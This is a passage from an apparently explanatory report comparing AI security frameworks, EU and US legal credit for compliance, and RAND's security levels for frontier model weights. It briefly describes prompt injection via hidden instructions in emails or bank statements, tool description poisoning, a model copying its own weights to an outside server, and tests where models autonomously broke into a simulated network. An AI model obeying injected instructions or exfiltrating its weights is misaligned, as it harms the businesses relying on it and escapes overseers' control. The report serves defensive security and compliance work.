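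A broad hub entry causes the same problem even when every link is correct. An email filter and a check on new tools both belong under "protect the agent from manipulation", but a company with the filter may not have the check. A chain is safe when every link means "equal", or when every link means "subset of" in the same direction. For most other chains, a person needs to compare the two ends. Scarfone and colleagues warn of a similar problem with "supports", since A may support B in one way and B may support C in another.

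Coverage percentages also don't show how much two frameworks overlap. If two frameworks each address seven of a hub's ten entries, they share between four and seven of them. If each addresses five, they may share none.

In a small test reported in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) mapped 20 controls from the AI Controls Matrix to FAIR-CAM, a model that sorts controls by how they reduce risk. A chain of published mappings through a third framework, the CIS Controls, reached FAIR-CAM for only 11 of the 20, so someone who relied on the chain alone would have had no answer for the other nine. The chain agreed with a language model's direct mapping for seven of the 11. We can't tell from the test which method was wrong for the other four.

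### Threats with several matches

Shen and colleagues found that a threat could have several approximate matches and no good one, as with the approved tool that later changes its behavior. Another of their examples is tool description poisoning, in which an attacker edits the text a model reads when deciding which tool to use. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for this, so someone who needed a match would have to choose "Supply Chain Compromise". Shen and colleagues call this mapping artificial because the mechanism is entirely different. A security team that followed it might check where the tool's software came from without reading the description.

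Their own mapping method avoids some of this by recording whether an existing framework covers each threat fully, partially, or not at all. They also merged threats that had the same cause and attack surface and separated those that needed different defenses. The "partially" rating is useful because it shows readers that the existing entry is not enough.

### Editions that change

A mapping goes out of date when either framework changes. Guilherme's April version uses the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list, so most of its entry numbers no longer match the current list. Labels in older test reports have the same problem.

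The frameworks that the crosswalk maps to also change. The April version maps risks to version 4.0.3 of OWASP's verification standard, which version 5.0 had already replaced. It also describes one file as covering Articles 14, 15 and 52 of the EU AI Act. In the 2021 draft, Article 52 contained the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, which is in Article 50 of the adopted law. If the file refers to that duty, the article number is out of date.

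Even simple descriptions of the project go out of date. Guilherme gives the number of frameworks as 20 in one place and 16 in another, and lists 23 mappings for the LLM list. The project has a script that checks the frameworks for changes every week, which should help if someone acts on its alerts.

Microsoft acknowledges the problem in its mapping between its toolkit for governing agents and OWASP's MCP list. It says the mapping reflects version 0.1 of the list, which is still in beta, and promises to update the mapping when OWASP finishes the list.

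### Mappers who disagree

Two mappings of the same entry can differ and both be reasonable. *Framework Mapping and Comparison* links OWASP's prompt injection entry to two ATLAS techniques, LLM prompt injection and the crafting of adversarial data. AATMF links direct prompt injection only to the ATLAS technique of that name. The link to crafting adversarial data is accurate, because attackers craft data for an injection, but it may not tell a defender anything new. NIST recommends recording only the strongest direct relationships, because otherwise the links become too numerous to be useful.

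AATMF's choice of NIST entry is harder to defend. It links prompt injection to Measure 2.5, which covers whether a system is valid and reliable, although Measure 2.7 explicitly covers security and resilience. An organization that prepared evidence under Measure 2.5 might document how accurately its chatbot answers questions and leave out attacks, even though a chatbot that follows an attacker's instructions is arguably unreliable.

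If mappers gave a written reason for each link, readers could judge such choices. They could also see whether two mappers disagree about the risk, the control or only the purpose of the table.

### Coverage depends on the direction

OWASP has also published a mapping between its agentic list and AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that comes with audits and insurance. OWASP describes it as bidirectional, meaning readers can start from either side. The shop could start from goal hijack and find the requirements that help against it, while an auditor could start from a requirement and find the risks it addresses. The links are the same in both directions, but the percentage covered usually differs. If all ten risks had at least one matching requirement, but only 20 of 50 requirements matched a risk, the mapping would cover 100% of the risks and 40% of the requirements.

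The Art of Service, a commercial website, offers more than 306,000 AI-assisted mappings among 692 frameworks. Automation is attractive at this scale because the frameworks form about 239,000 pairs, and a specialist who spent an hour on each would need more than a century of full-time work.

The Art of Service's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs OWASP Top 10:2025* reports that the web list covers 62% of the AI list. The reverse page, *OWASP Top 10:2025 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, reports that the AI list covers 50% of the web list. Both pages use the same 11 links, but the percentages differ because those links connect five of the site's eight AI entries to five of the ten web entries.

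OWASP's AI list has ten entries, not eight. The site merged several of them, combining prompt injection and the leakage of hidden instructions into a single control. The Art of Service's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* also has a heading for governance and change management, which is not one of OWASP's ten risks, yet it marks the list as "Verified". The five linked controls contain nine of OWASP's entries, so the same links would give 90% if counted by entry.

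The links themselves are doubtful. The site connects prompt injection to broken access control, cryptographic failures, outdated components and authentication failures, but not to the web list's own entry on injection. It also combines names from OWASP's 2021 web list with 2025 numbers, so it links AI supply chain risks to "A03:2025 Injection". The number is correct, but the 2025 list's name for that entry is software supply chain failures.

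Frameworks with little in common can still get a high coverage score. The Art of Service's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs ISO/IEC 27400:2022* compares the AI list with a standard for connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. It links prompt injection to "Secure Device Design" and reports 50% coverage. Only 3 of the device standard's 27 controls are linked to anything on the AI list, so coverage in the other direction would be 11%.

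To its credit, The Art of Service explains that its headline figure of 62% counts candidate links before any review. It sells a reviewed crosswalk for $299 but publishes no reviewed figure for these pairs, because it says an unreviewed number "would be worse than reporting none". Yet the unreviewed 62% is still at the top of the page, where buyers will see it first.

OWASP's project has its own scoring tool. In the April version, a company selects the frameworks it has implemented and sees which risks they leave uncovered. The tool labels a score based only on these selections "Self-Assessed". To reach "Tool-Validated", the company must upload evidence for at least 20 entries, such as results from the attack tools garak and PyRIT. Such results are a better basis for a score, but the scoring tool also accepts the crosswalk's own compliance reports, which are derived from the mapping.

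### How well software maps controls

Researchers can test automated mapping by comparing it with specialists' work. *SMSI* (Radaideh and Khreis, 2026), a course project at the University of Ottawa, did this for older frameworks. It tested several language-processing models on 94 attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, using an expert table that links the techniques to controls in NIST SP 800-53. The best model put at least one correct control among its first ten suggestions for 79.8% of the techniques. The catalogue has about 1,000 controls, so a list of ten saves a specialist a lot of reading, but for 19 techniques the list contained none of the experts' controls.

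Linking known software vulnerabilities to the attack techniques they enable was harder. A large language model's first answer was a correct technique for 51.8% of 419 vulnerabilities. The experts often chose several techniques for one vulnerability, so even a correct first answer could leave others out.

Such tests treat the expert table as the truth, so any mistake in it counts against the model. Software can also easily get a perfect score by copying the table. Part of Radaideh and Khreis's system looks controls up directly in the expert table, and they report a precision of 1.0 for it. That score doesn't measure how well software would map an AI framework that no expert has mapped yet.

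Voicu looked at an AI framework and at more than accuracy. If 60% of controls belong in one category, a model that always chooses that category is right 60% of the time without understanding anything. Voicu therefore used kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If they agree on 85% of items and chance would produce 60%, kappa is 0.63 ((0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60)). These were the results for the language model:

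| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with one human expert | Kappa of 0.847 |
| Use of categories that exist in FAIR-CAM | No violations of 82 rules |
| Agreement with the chain through the CIS Controls | 7 of 11 controls |
| Telling apart similar controls with different roles | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Same answer after rewording | 79% |

Agreement with the expert is high, and Voicu considers the mappings trustworthy in aggregate. The same test also produced a higher kappa of 0.924, but that result is less impressive because three of the four raters were runs of the same model.

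The model did badly on the similar pairs. It often confused controls that assess a threat with controls that resist it. A crosswalk with that error could credit the shop with blocking malicious emails when it had only tested the chatbot with them. The result covers only eight pairs, so it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Even at 76%, the model would get roughly a quarter of such pairs wrong.

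Human specialists also disagree, and Voicu points out that it makes no sense to demand a kappa of 0.90 from a model on a task where analysts reach only 0.65 with each other. Software seems good enough to propose links and catch invented categories, but a person still has to read the difficult cases. Neither a confident explanation from the model nor a high average score shows which cases those are.

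### Making a sound crosswalk

Most of these errors can be prevented with modest effort. A company or publisher could use the following procedure, which combines NIST's advice with checks for the problems above.

1. Write down who will use the crosswalk and for what decision. Give the edition and date of both frameworks, and the full name of each entry as well as its number.
2. Compare entries of the same kind. If one side lists risks, restate each risk as a goal before linking it to a control.
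3. Choose a small set of relations, such as "equal", "partly overlaps" and "supports", and write a one-sentence reason for every link.
4. Have two specialists map the same sample independently. Include similar entries with different roles, and settle the disagreements before mapping the rest.
5. Record "no match" explicitly, so that readers can tell a gap from an entry nobody has examined. Then work through the table in the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals missing links.
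6. Use software and chains through a hub to suggest links, and have a person compare the two original texts before accepting them.
7. Publish the number of entries behind any percentage, in both directions, and name the person who will update the table when an edition changes.

A crosswalk made this way can save a company a lot of repeated work. If an auditor has already tested the shop's payment login under ISO/IEC 27001, the shop can give the same evidence to a customer who asks about excessive agency. The shop still has to check whether the audit covered the chatbot's account, because the crosswalk links the standard's text to the risk and contains nothing about the shop. Whether the evidence protects the shop legally depends on the applicable law.

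The empty cells may be the most valuable part of the mapping. If the shop follows three frameworks and none has a control for instructions hidden in an email, complying with all three will not solve that problem. Once it sees this gap, the shop could consult a more specific guide, or ask an engineer to cap refunds without waiting for a framework to require it.

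## When following a voluntary framework counts in law

A company can follow a voluntary framework carefully and still get no legal credit for it. The EU AI Act gives companies credit for following particular European standards. Several US states have safe harbor laws, which give a company some protection from liability if it followed a recognized security framework before a data breach. Neither the Act nor the state laws give much weight to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

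### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Its fifth paragraph requires providers (the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name) to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks: poisoned training data, poisoned components used in training, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* gives the same list of attacks in its summary of the draft European standard.

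The online shop's refund chatbot probably isn't high-risk, but suppose the shop also offers installment plans and builds an AI system to score applicants' creditworthiness. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An applicant could upload a bank statement with hidden instructions for the model to report a high income. The shop would need a defense against this because Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err, though it doesn't mention prompt injection by name.

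The shop has until December 2, 2027 to comply. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before that date, postponed it. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. Legislators said they delayed the deadlines partly because the standards were late.

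Systems that are on the market before the deadline also get a grace period. The provider can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding products that already work, but it could discourage a provider from redesigning an old system to make it more secure, since a significant redesign would make the system subject to the full set of duties.

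### Which standards create a presumption

Under Article 40, a company that follows a harmonized standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonized standards at the European Commission's request, and a standard gives rise to the presumption only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. The company must still meet the legal requirements, and an authority can still show that its system is insecure.

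ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework have no such status. A crosswalk that links them to Article 15 can help the shop find evidence, but even an accurate one creates no presumption. The shop may still use its ISO records and test results to prove compliance directly.

The amended Act also counts a high-risk AI system as meeting the Article 15 requirements if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and its declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act is another EU law, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Codes of practice under the AI Act do not create a presumption of conformity.

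The first standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, it is a home-grown European standard meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the Act's rules on quality management. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert.

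EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission limits the presumption to the requirements that a standard, or the relevant part of it, covers. The shop could therefore follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove separately that its credit scorer resists attacks.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the German public consultation closed on July 15, and a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, recent enough to include the published EN 18286, shows prEN 18282 as under development. The Commission cited EN 18286 94 days after its adoption. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long, the standards bodies would have to adopt it by August 30, 2027, for its citation to take effect by the December deadline.

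To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to be published without a final vote when the consultation has a positive outcome. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, so a standard might be published with a serious gap that a security researcher had already pointed out.

The table of contents in the May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), suggests where such a gap might be. For data poisoning and most of the other attacks in Article 15, the draft has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. Threats to generative AI, including large language models, get about a page that isn't divided this way. If the shop builds its credit scorer on a language model, it may need that page most.

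The draft is stricter about testing than most voluntary frameworks. It has sections on adversarial testing, red teaming and acceptance criteria, which state what a system must achieve to pass. It covers AI management systems, the subject of ISO/IEC 42001, only in an annex of recommendations. The draft also includes a crosswalk, an annex that links its clauses to the Act. This resembles the tables that OWASP and others publish, but it is part of a standard that the Commission can review and cite.

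These standards can decide how companies prove that they obey the law, so it matters who writes them. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, had asked the Commission about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised transparency with the Commission in November (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

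### One requirement in three frameworks

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act hide three differences, including their legal status and what they govern. The Act is binding, while the other two are voluntary. The Act regulates AI systems and the companies responsible for them, the NIST framework organizes the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organization's management system.

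Third, they define risk differently. Under the Act, a system's risk class depends largely on whether its intended use is on a list. NIST asks organizations to assess likelihood and harm in context, and ISO expects them to assess risk and keep reducing it. If the shop lends no more than €50 per customer, it could reasonably conclude under the NIST framework that its credit scorer poses little risk, yet the scorer would still be high-risk under the Act. Dhiman recommends recording all of these results instead of averaging them.

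A match can fail, for example, on the requirement to resist malicious inputs. Suppose the shop tests its credit scorer with 100 doctored bank statements and 30 of them lead to loan approvals.

| | AI Act, Article 15 | NIST framework, Measure 2.7 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop must do | Make the scorer resilient to attack | Evaluate and document its security and resilience | Run a system for managing AI risks |
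| Main evidence | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Test results and a written evaluation | Audit records and a certificate |
| Effect of the 30 successes | Probably a violation if the shop leaves the scorer as it is | The shop has met this outcome once it documents the result | The shop can keep its certificate if it follows its procedures for such problems |

A crosswalk could correctly link all three entries, because each involves security. They intersect, in NIST's vocabulary for mappings. But a test report that satisfies Measure 2.7 could also be evidence that the shop is breaking Article 15. The shop would have to respond to the problem to follow other parts of the NIST framework, but it could decide for itself how much risk to tolerate.

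Dhiman's point about legal status is the strongest of the three because it follows directly from Article 40. The frameworks differ less clearly in what they govern. Dhiman lists NIST's subject as the risk-management function in one table and as the AI system in its social and technical context in another. Dhiman also calls it a "category error" to treat a voluntary certificate as evidence of statutory compliance. That is right if it means a certificate can't replace a conformity assessment, but the records behind the certificate may still help a company prove that it complies.

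Despite these differences, Dhiman thinks companies can use one set of controls and records for all three frameworks, as long as they label each record with the requirement it serves. He has not yet tested this in a company. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) takes a similar approach to transport systems, where a carmaker, a roadside operator and a cloud company may each hold part of the evidence. It reduces 154 obligations (55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from the NIST framework) to 12 controls.

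Butt and colleagues then ran their software on four invented deployments. In those that included vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services, the combined approach needed 45.9% fewer documents than separate compliance programs, and 80% of the documents served all three frameworks. However, Butt and colleagues built the catalogue that the software measured, and they state that the results do not establish readiness to comply. An auditor or regulator might not accept one document for three purposes, particularly if it reports a test that a system failed.

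### American safe harbors for data breaches

Laws in Ohio, Utah and Connecticut instead let companies choose from a list of established security frameworks. A company that follows one gets an advantage in court if someone sues it after a data breach.

| State | Year the law took effect | Protection | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2018 | A defense against tort claims that inadequate security led to the breach | Does not cover claims for breach of contract |
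| Utah | 2021 | A similar defense, which can also cover the company's response and its notices to customers | Unavailable if the company knew of the threat, failed to act in reasonable time, and the threat caused the breach |
| Connecticut | 2021 | No punitive damages in tort cases | Unavailable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and victims can still recover their losses |

A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which a victim can sue without a contract. Ohio and Utah provide an affirmative defense, which means the company must prove that it qualifies. In Ohio, it must show that it created, maintained and complied with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The program must include administrative, technical and physical safeguards, and its scale must suit the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

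Ohio's list includes NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, NIST SP 800-53, the CIS Controls (a catalogue of basic safeguards) and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. The payment card standard counts only if a company also follows another listed framework. None of the three states lists the NIST AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or OWASP's lists by name. A company might argue that ISO/IEC 27090, the new guidance on AI attacks, belongs to the ISO/IEC 27000 family, but relying on ISO/IEC 27001 would be safer.

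These laws probably don't help the shop if a malicious email makes its chatbot issue a $400 refund, because the shop has lost money, not personal data. They might help if the email makes the chatbot send out the customer database, but the shop would have to show that its security program conformed to a framework such as ISO/IEC 27001 and that it had followed the program. If its policy required a quarterly review of every privileged account, and nobody had ever reviewed the chatbot's account, the customers' lawyers would have a strong argument that the shop hadn't followed its program.

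Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a listed framework changes, and Connecticut gives them six months. These grace periods handle new editions better than the old payment card clause that tied merchants to OWASP's current guide. The EU is stricter still, because the Commission cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026.

### State AI laws that name NIST

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies an affirmative defense based partly on following the NIST AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman notes that the state postponed the law to June 30, 2026, and replaced it in May, before it took effect. The replacement, which applies from January 1, 2027, drops the defense, so companies that adopted either framework mainly for that protection will not get it.

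In Texas, following a NIST document on AI can help a company avoid liability. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework for managing AI risk. If it discovers the violation through testing, including red teaming, it can avoid liability without showing that it follows any framework.

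Texas therefore rewards companies for finding problems, which is a better incentive than rewarding them for having a policy. But the law does little for AI security specifically. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and it doesn't protect a company from customers who sue over stolen data. Following the NIST framework also gives no protection against a claim under the EU AI Act, even one about the same system.

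### Does legal credit reward security or paperwork?

No company seems to have won a widely reported judgment in a breach case by proving one of the three states' defenses. This isn't surprising, because most breach lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement before a court examines the company's security in detail. A defense could still affect how much a company pays in a settlement, but the parties rarely disclose why they agreed on a particular sum.

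Supporters of safe harbors can point out that the laws require a company to comply with its program as well as write it, and that Utah requires the program to be in place at the time of the breach. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand access logs and question engineers under oath. This is much tougher than a vendor questionnaire, and the prospect of it gives a company a reason to check whether its safeguards work. The laws also give a small company a definite target, which a general duty to take "reasonable" care does not.

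Critics object mainly to the word "reasonably", because two experts can disagree about whether a program reasonably conforms to a broad framework. A company with many written policies also has more evidence to show a judge than one with good engineering but poor records. Another objection is that victims of a successful attack may lose compensation. This applies less to Connecticut's law, which removes only punitive damages.

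A simple calculation shows why the courts' scrutiny matters. Suppose a company has a 2% chance per year of a breach that would cost it $2 million in damages. If a real security program would give it a 50% chance of escaping those damages through the defense, the defense is worth $20,000 a year (0.02 × $2,000,000 × 0.5). That would help with the cost of a $200,000 program but wouldn't cover it. If a $10,000 set of documents alone had the same chance in court, the law would mainly encourage companies to buy documents. If judges rejected the defense nine times out of ten when a company had only documents, the documents' legal value would fall to $4,000, less than they cost.

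Courts have rarely tested the defenses, so nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. A company that wants legal protection would be wise to keep evidence that its safeguards worked before the breach, such as dated test results, logs of blocked attacks and records of the repairs that followed. For the shop, a log showing that the payment system had rejected refunds above $40 for the past year would be more convincing than a policy requiring it to.

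## Security standards for frontier model weights compared with enterprise frameworks

Once someone has copied the weights (learned numbers) of the model behind the online shop's chatbot, the company that trained the model can't get the copy back, switch it off or add a safeguard to it. By contrast, if a malicious email costs the shop $400, the shop can lower its refund cap and perhaps recover the money. The best-known guide to preventing weight theft comes from RAND, an American research institute, which organizes its advice by the kind of attacker a developer has to stop. That attacker may be a foreign state.

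### Why weights need their own guide

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals a model's weights benefits from that spending and from the developer's data and research, and needs little more than computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

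Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets. They take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design and describe it to a new employer. But customers use the model online around the clock, so the developer can't keep the weights offline.

A shop bears most of the loss when its chatbot fails, so the NIST framework can reasonably let it choose how much risk to tolerate. But if a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the developer's security. RAND prefers defined levels partly for this reason, though it acknowledges that a fixed list can distract a security team from its own weak points. The levels don't apply to open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights.

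### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The specialists helped estimate how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker. RAND generally placed a defense at the lowest security level where the attacker could plausibly carry out the attack that the defense is meant to stop.

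| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, multifactor login, minimal permissions |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by several people, an elite red team |
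| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware |

Each security level (SL) includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 9% with two layers, about 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. The chance would be higher if the layers shared a weakness, such as an administrator who could switch them all off.

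The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. A developer that implemented every SL5 measure could therefore be less sure of meeting that level's goal than one that implemented every SL2 measure. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and in 2024 it said that SL5 was not yet achievable.

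### Work since 2024

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top security level into something a developer could build. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data center operators. The group's first standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), dates from March 2026 and sets out requirements for AI data centers.

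The June update of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls and aims to protect against state attackers by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers have to plan years ahead. Like NIST's proposed overlays for AI, the standard adapts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue.

One of its controls physically limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, in case every other defense fails. Copying two terabytes of weights would take a thief 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second. The slower connection could still carry about 170,000 words of ordinary replies every second. A thief could save time by compressing the file, but staff would probably still have days to notice. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal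 work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods that developers use to improve their models. It lists 44 ways to steal these methods and defines another five security levels. The methods are harder to contain than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national program to reach SL5. The 2024 report had already said that developers would probably need help from the national security community.

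### RAND's measures beside the enterprise lists

OWASP's first LLM list, in 2023, had a separate entry for model theft. The 2025 edition moved the subject into "unbounded consumption", the entry on runaway use of computing resources, and treated it mainly as copying a model through large numbers of queries. That suits most of the list's readers, who rent a model and hold no weights. A developer that holds its own weights would find little in the list about someone copying the file from a server.

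RAND's security levels leave out just as much. They exclude poisoned training data and any prompt injection that doesn't cause a computer to run code, so they don't cover the shop's malicious email. A developer could reach SL5 and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in white text.

RAND drew on ATLAS but did not organize its list of attacks around it, because ATLAS has a broader purpose than preventing the theft of weights. The table compares seven of RAND's measures with the closest entries in three enterprise frameworks.

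| RAND measure | First level | MITRE ATLAS | ISO/IEC 27001 | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored weights | SL1 | Encrypt sensitive information | Use of cryptography (A.8.24) | Protection of information at rest (SC-28) |
| Limit queries from one login | SL3 | Restrict the number of model queries | No specific entry | No specific entry |
| Require several people to authorize sensitive access | SL3 | No specific entry | Segregation of duties (A.5.3), which is broader | Dual authorization (AC-3(2)) |
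| Run an insider threat program | SL3 | No specific entry | Screening of staff (A.6.1), which covers part of it | Insider threat program (PM-12) |
| Stop equipment from leaking signals | SL4 | No specific entry | Equipment protection (A.7.8), which is broader | Information leakage (PE-19) |
| Limit outgoing data in hardware | SL4 | No specific entry | Data leakage prevention (A.8.12), without a hardware limit | Boundary protection (SC-7), without a set rate |
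| Have eight independent layers | SL5 | No specific entry | No specific entry | Defense in depth (PL-8(1)), without a number |

NIST's catalogue comes closest to the standards for frontier model weights, probably because the US government wrote it for its own systems, some of which foreign states try to break into. ATLAS is most useful for attacks through the model itself, such as sending it enough queries to imitate it. No framework in the table sets a hardware limit on how fast weights can leave the system or requires a particular number of layers of defence.

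Controls on the same subject can differ greatly in strictness. A company that keeps encrypted weights on a researcher's laptop can meet ISO's control on cryptography if its own risk assessment allows this, but it would not meet RAND's SL2.

RAND also uses enterprise standards as components of its security levels (SLs). SL3 includes the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 as just one of about 40 items. SL4 adds FedRAMP's strictest requirements for cloud services, and SL5 adds protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence. The Pentagon could take the same approach in the AI framework that Congress requires under section 1513.

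### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that calls for stronger security as models become more capable. They revise these policies often, and the 2025 versions differ mainly in how clearly they specify which attackers the security is meant to stop.

Anthropic activated a standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard included more than 100 controls, such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize sensitive access. It was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent, although they share a number.

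Using RAND's scale, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended that the whole industry adopt security in line with SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not indicate the level that Google had reached.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI named no RAND level but said it would halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" capability threshold until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in November 2026 and launched it with tighter limits on hacking help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). By then, OpenAI had presumably specified the controls or changed the rule. The limits on hacking help apply to customers' requests, so they are not evidence of how well OpenAI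 guards the model's weights.

No outside auditor seems to have published a finding that any of the three companies meets a particular RAND level. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading developers at roughly SL3, which would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. That estimate may have been too high for some of them in 2025, when a speaker said in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

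The same newsletter article describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model. Unauthorized use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights. But someone trying to steal weights could also start with a contractor, and RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer.

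### The White House accord

Outside auditors are due at these companies soon. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

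By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

The published commitments don't mention weights. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Companies already do some of this work. OpenAI, for example, monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools for outside customers. A company could meet this standard without reducing the number of employees who can copy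 the weights. The standard overlaps with weight security in one case, because a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would clearly be using a system in an unexpected way.

Each company also sets its own standards, so an auditor may only be able to confirm that the company followed them. The audits would be more informative if each company said which RAND level it claims to meet and let the auditor try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. RAND already includes automated and manual theft attempts at SL4.

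### Which attacker each level should now assume

In its scale, RAND assumes that more skilled attacks cost more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has produced strong evidence against this. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

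*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had a deliberate weak route, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 78% at 95% confidence (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

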